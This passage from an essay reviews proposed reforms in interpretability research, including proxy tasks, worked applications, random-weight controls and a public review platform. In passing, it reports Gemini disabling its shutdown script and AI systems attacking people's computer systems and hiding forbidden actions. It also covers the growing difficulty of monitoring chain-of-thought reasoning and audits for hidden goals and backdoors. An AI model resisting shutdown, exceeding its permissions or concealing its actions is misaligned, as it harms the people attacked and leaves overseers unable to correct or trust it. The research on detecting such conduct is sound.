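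The DeepMind team's defence is to keep asking how doing well on a task might fail to serve the real goal, and to change the task when that happens. That works for a team that cares about the goal. But a conference reviewer sees only the finished paper, and can't tell whether the authors dropped a task because it was misleading or because their method did badly. If a conference settled on a few approved tasks to prevent this, it would create the fixed targets that the team warns about. This is a good argument against the strongest form of the requirement, and for letting authors propose and defend their own tasks.

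### Understanding and intervention

The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* makes a different objection to the DeepMind team's approach. It argues that researchers who judge their work both by what it teaches them about how a model works and by how much it improves some measure of the model's behaviour will end up using only the second standard, because a higher number is easier to recognise as progress. They have to do the extra work of dealing with a model's internals while competing with people who skip that work. The research that survives is then whatever beat the simple baselines, whether or not anyone learned anything from it.

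The blogger's main example is the natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in English. Its inventors admit that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the describing model might infer things the activation doesn't contain. The blogger concludes that the method doesn't explain how the model works, and that it may also fail as a safety tool because it could report thoughts that an auditor is looking for but the model never had.

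The first half of this is largely right, but the second is too pessimistic. An auditor can use an unreliable source if there is another way to check its information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods, and their agents beat the baselines on models with known faults.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues respond to the general worry by arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. One such task is finding a hidden goal. Another is deriving a surprising prediction from an explanation and checking whether it comes true, which doesn't require improving a benchmark score. The team did this when it predicted that a clearer prompt would stop Gemini from disabling its shutdown script.

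This reply works for findings but less well for methods. The team solved the Gemini case by reading the chain of thought, so an elaborate tool for studying activations would have lost to that baseline even if it had reached the same correct explanation. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to understand Gemini, but it may matter a great deal to someone who wants tools that will work on future models. The chain of thought may not stay informative, and a method that loses to reading it in 2026 could be the only one that works two years later. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

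The DeepMind team suggests a way round this. Researchers can simulate a future in which people can't reliably interpret what a model writes by not reading the model's output themselves and showing it only to a weaker model. Reviewers could accept an application with such a restriction if the authors explained which future difficulty it was meant to represent. Reviewers would need to judge that explanation strictly, because almost any method can come out best if its authors rule out enough competing methods.

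### Early methods and small budgets

A new technique is often worse than the established ones at first. If reviewers had insisted in 2023 that SAEs beat linear probes, they might have rejected the early papers, and the field would have learned less about what SAEs can and can't do. Bau's defence of curiosity also applies here, since a method's most useful application may be one its inventors never consider.

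Workshops and journals such as TMLR could take early methods while the large conferences required more. But doctoral students need papers that employers respect, which are mostly conference papers. The middle version of the requirement handles this problem better, because authors could explain that a method was too new for an application and say what result would show it was ready. Reviewers could reasonably be less willing to accept that explanation for the fortieth variant of a method than for the first.

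Calls for more realistic experiments could also discourage researchers who can't afford much computing power, such as a student with one graphics card. Orgad and colleagues ask for large models and realistic data, though only as an ideal, and they accept that simple settings are valuable as controlled tests. Nanda, Engels and colleagues are wary of toy models and very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, because what researchers learn from them may not carry over.

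Researchers outside AI companies can run the baselines, since prompting takes almost no resources. The DeepMind team points out that its preference for simple techniques should help these researchers most, because such techniques usually need less computing power and engineering. Applications can also be small, as in the backdoor study by Petrowitsch and colleagues, which used a model with only 4 billion parameters. But outsiders can't audit a company's unreleased model, so to be fair, reviewers would have to judge an application by how well it tests the method, not by how famous the model is.

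### Continuous reviewing

A worked application would not have prevented one of the field's clearest disagreements. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of how small neural networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining mathematical objects, such as performing one shuffle of a pack of cards after another. In 2024 Stander and colleagues published a contradictory explanation of the same mechanism. Both papers had passed peer review and looked credible. Wilson Wu and colleagues then showed that each was partly correct, but that the two teams had run their experiments too differently for the results to be compared directly.

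In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that one round of review before publication isn't enough. They propose a public platform where researchers could criticise and extend a study after it appears. It would hold results that seldom make a paper by themselves, such as failed experiments, replications, partial results and small corrections, along with the code behind them. Similar material is now scattered across forums, social media and private messages. In one LessWrong comment, for instance, a researcher reported retesting a well-known circuit with a stricter method and recovering only a fraction of the effect the original measure had suggested.

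Users of the platform would also debate guidelines for good experiments, link each guideline to the evidence for it, and revise them as the field learned more. One example from Lan and colleagues concerns absorption. Researchers who claim that a latent represents a concept would check how often the latent fails to activate when the concept is present. Other fields have adopted similar standards. In 2001, for example, biologists agreed on the minimum information to report about experiments with microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

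The most ambitious part of the plan is a record of what each claim depends on. If ten papers relied on a test that somebody later showed to be faulty, the system would mark the claims in all ten as doubtful and alert the people who follow them. Lan and colleagues suggest using AI agents to trace these connections, with humans checking the results. They don't want the resulting scores to settle disputes, because a study can pass every item on a checklist and still be wrong.

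They suggest that the platform could store, among other things, a feature or circuit that someone has found with existing methods and that is "not novel enough for a paper". They evidently expect reviewers to reject such findings. The platform would give researchers somewhere to share them, but it might also confirm the findings' lower status, because a search committee that ignores blog posts could just as easily ignore entries on a platform.

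Lan and colleagues recognise that researchers under pressure to publish new papers gain little from checking small parts of old ones. Their platform would therefore show each user's reviews, replications and corrections on a public profile, in the hope that employers would come to value it as they value a programmer's GitHub record. The platform doesn't yet have a community of users. Lan and colleagues describe it as an experiment and plan to test it, possibly through surveys and workshops.

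### Outlets for negative results and replications

Researchers with a failed experiment already have several places to publish it. Lan and colleagues mention the Journal of Interesting Negative Results and ReproducedPapers.org, a site that collects reproductions of machine-learning papers. Second Look Research aims to produce open replications of interpretability and AI safety studies. TMLR and NeurIPS also accept some of this work.

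Laboratories also have informal outlets. Anthropic's interpretability team uses its *Circuits Updates* partly for minor points that it is unlikely to turn into a paper. DeepMind published its negative results on SAEs in a blog post, and they soon became part of the debate over whether to keep working on SAEs. A blog can therefore do most of what a journal would for an established team. An unknown student who gets the same result needs a journal more, because readers have less reason to trust it.

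Negative results matter especially for methods. If nine teams try a new SAE on a practical problem and fail, and a tenth succeeds and publishes, readers will see a perfect record. Publishing the failures would correct that impression and might save an eleventh team several months. However, a failure is informative only if the team used the method competently and on a suitable model, and it is still unclear whether the failed replication of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 met those conditions.

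### Random networks as controls

Méloux and colleagues propose a reform that any researcher could adopt without permission. Before claiming that a method has revealed something a model learned, the researcher would run the same method on a copy of the model with random weights. If the results are about as good as those from the trained model, they are not evidence that the model learned anything.

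They demonstrate the problem with BERT, an older language model. They gave a randomised copy 300 sentences from film reviews and looked for patterns in its activations that tracked whether a review was positive. Many correlations passed the usual significance test, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance, though the network had learned nothing. Correcting for the number of tests should remove most of the correlations, but it doesn't solve the harder problem that a result can be much better than chance and still no better than a random network would give.

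Suppose a probe identifies sentiment correctly 90 percent of the time in a trained model, 40 percentage points above the 50 percent expected from guessing. If the same probe scores 75 percent on a copy of the model with random weights, only 15 of those points can reflect what the model learned. To check whether luck could explain those 15 points, a researcher can test the probe on 19 such copies. If training made no difference, the trained model would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest of the 20.

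When Méloux and colleagues applied a test of this kind to probing, it eliminated some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects substantially smaller. The control takes little compute for probes but more for SAEs, because the researcher has to train a new SAE on every random copy. Even one or two copies would be enough to catch the worst mistakes.

Méloux and colleagues call this a low bar. Comparison with a random network can identify an explanation that requires no learning, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that fit the trained model equally well. The rival accounts of group operations would probably both have passed this test. Large networks also contain backup routes, so when a researcher switches off one component, another may take over and make the first look unimportant. Méloux and colleagues therefore also want researchers to state exactly which questions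 an explanation should answer, and to test it against more specific alternatives, such as a partly trained copy of the same model.

A random control and a worked application catch different mistakes. A latent can reflect something the model learned without being useful, and a steering method can work well even when its inventors are wrong about why.

### What the laboratories now ask for

Companies can change what their researchers work on without waiting for conferences. Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 describes the current priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team: detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning, tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, and basic research on how models think and generalise. DeepMind's team had announced a shift towards practical tasks a year earlier.

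Much of the pressure at Anthropic came from incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what a model was thinking when it acted, and they may not be able to learn this from its written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigating an incident provides a worked application automatically, because it starts with a question about a particular model and somebody is waiting for the answer.

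Anthropic still develops methods. Lindsey considers it urgent to improve tools that monitor a model's activations directly, and he and Ayonrinde published the J++ lens two months before the update. But the purpose of the methods has changed. A researcher whose colleagues need to explain a recent incident has an obvious reason to prefer a tool that helps them do so over one that only reconstructs activations more accurately.

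The same company has also produced a good example of a worked application that no reviewer required. When Shone and Dunlap argued for studying individual neurons, they also published a companion study testing whether this was useful. The results were mixed, which makes the study more convincing. Trained classifiers usually did better than neurons at detecting harmful text, but neurons did help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

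Universities can't easily copy this approach. A professor can encourage students to work on practical problems, but the students will still apply for jobs with a list of publications. The companies' example may help indirectly, because many of those students hope to work for Anthropic or DeepMind and can see what the teams there now value.

### Evidence that the reforms work

The random-network control has the most direct support, since Méloux and colleagues showed that it removes some false results from standard probing analyses. This is evidence that the control works when people use it, but not that requiring it would improve the literature.

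The best evidence for proxy tasks is the DeepMind team's account of its own work on SAEs. The team doubts that it could have confidently decided to give SAEs less priority without trying them on practical tasks. But this is one team's recollection, and the team also gained another year of experience, which might have led it to the same view anyway.

The case for worked applications rests mostly on examples such as natural language autoencoders and the Jacobian lens. Both came from a rich company with access to its own models, and good methods are easier to apply than bad ones. Neither example therefore shows that adding an application makes a method more useful or more likely to spread.

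A conference could test this with fairly little effort. It could ask a random half of the authors submitting method papers to include an application with standard baselines or explain why they hadn't, and ask nothing extra of the other half. Three years later, someone who didn't know which group each paper was in could count how often other people had used each method to learn or do something. The organisers would also learn how many authors gave up, how many added a token demonstration, and how many found that a good prompt worked as well as their method.
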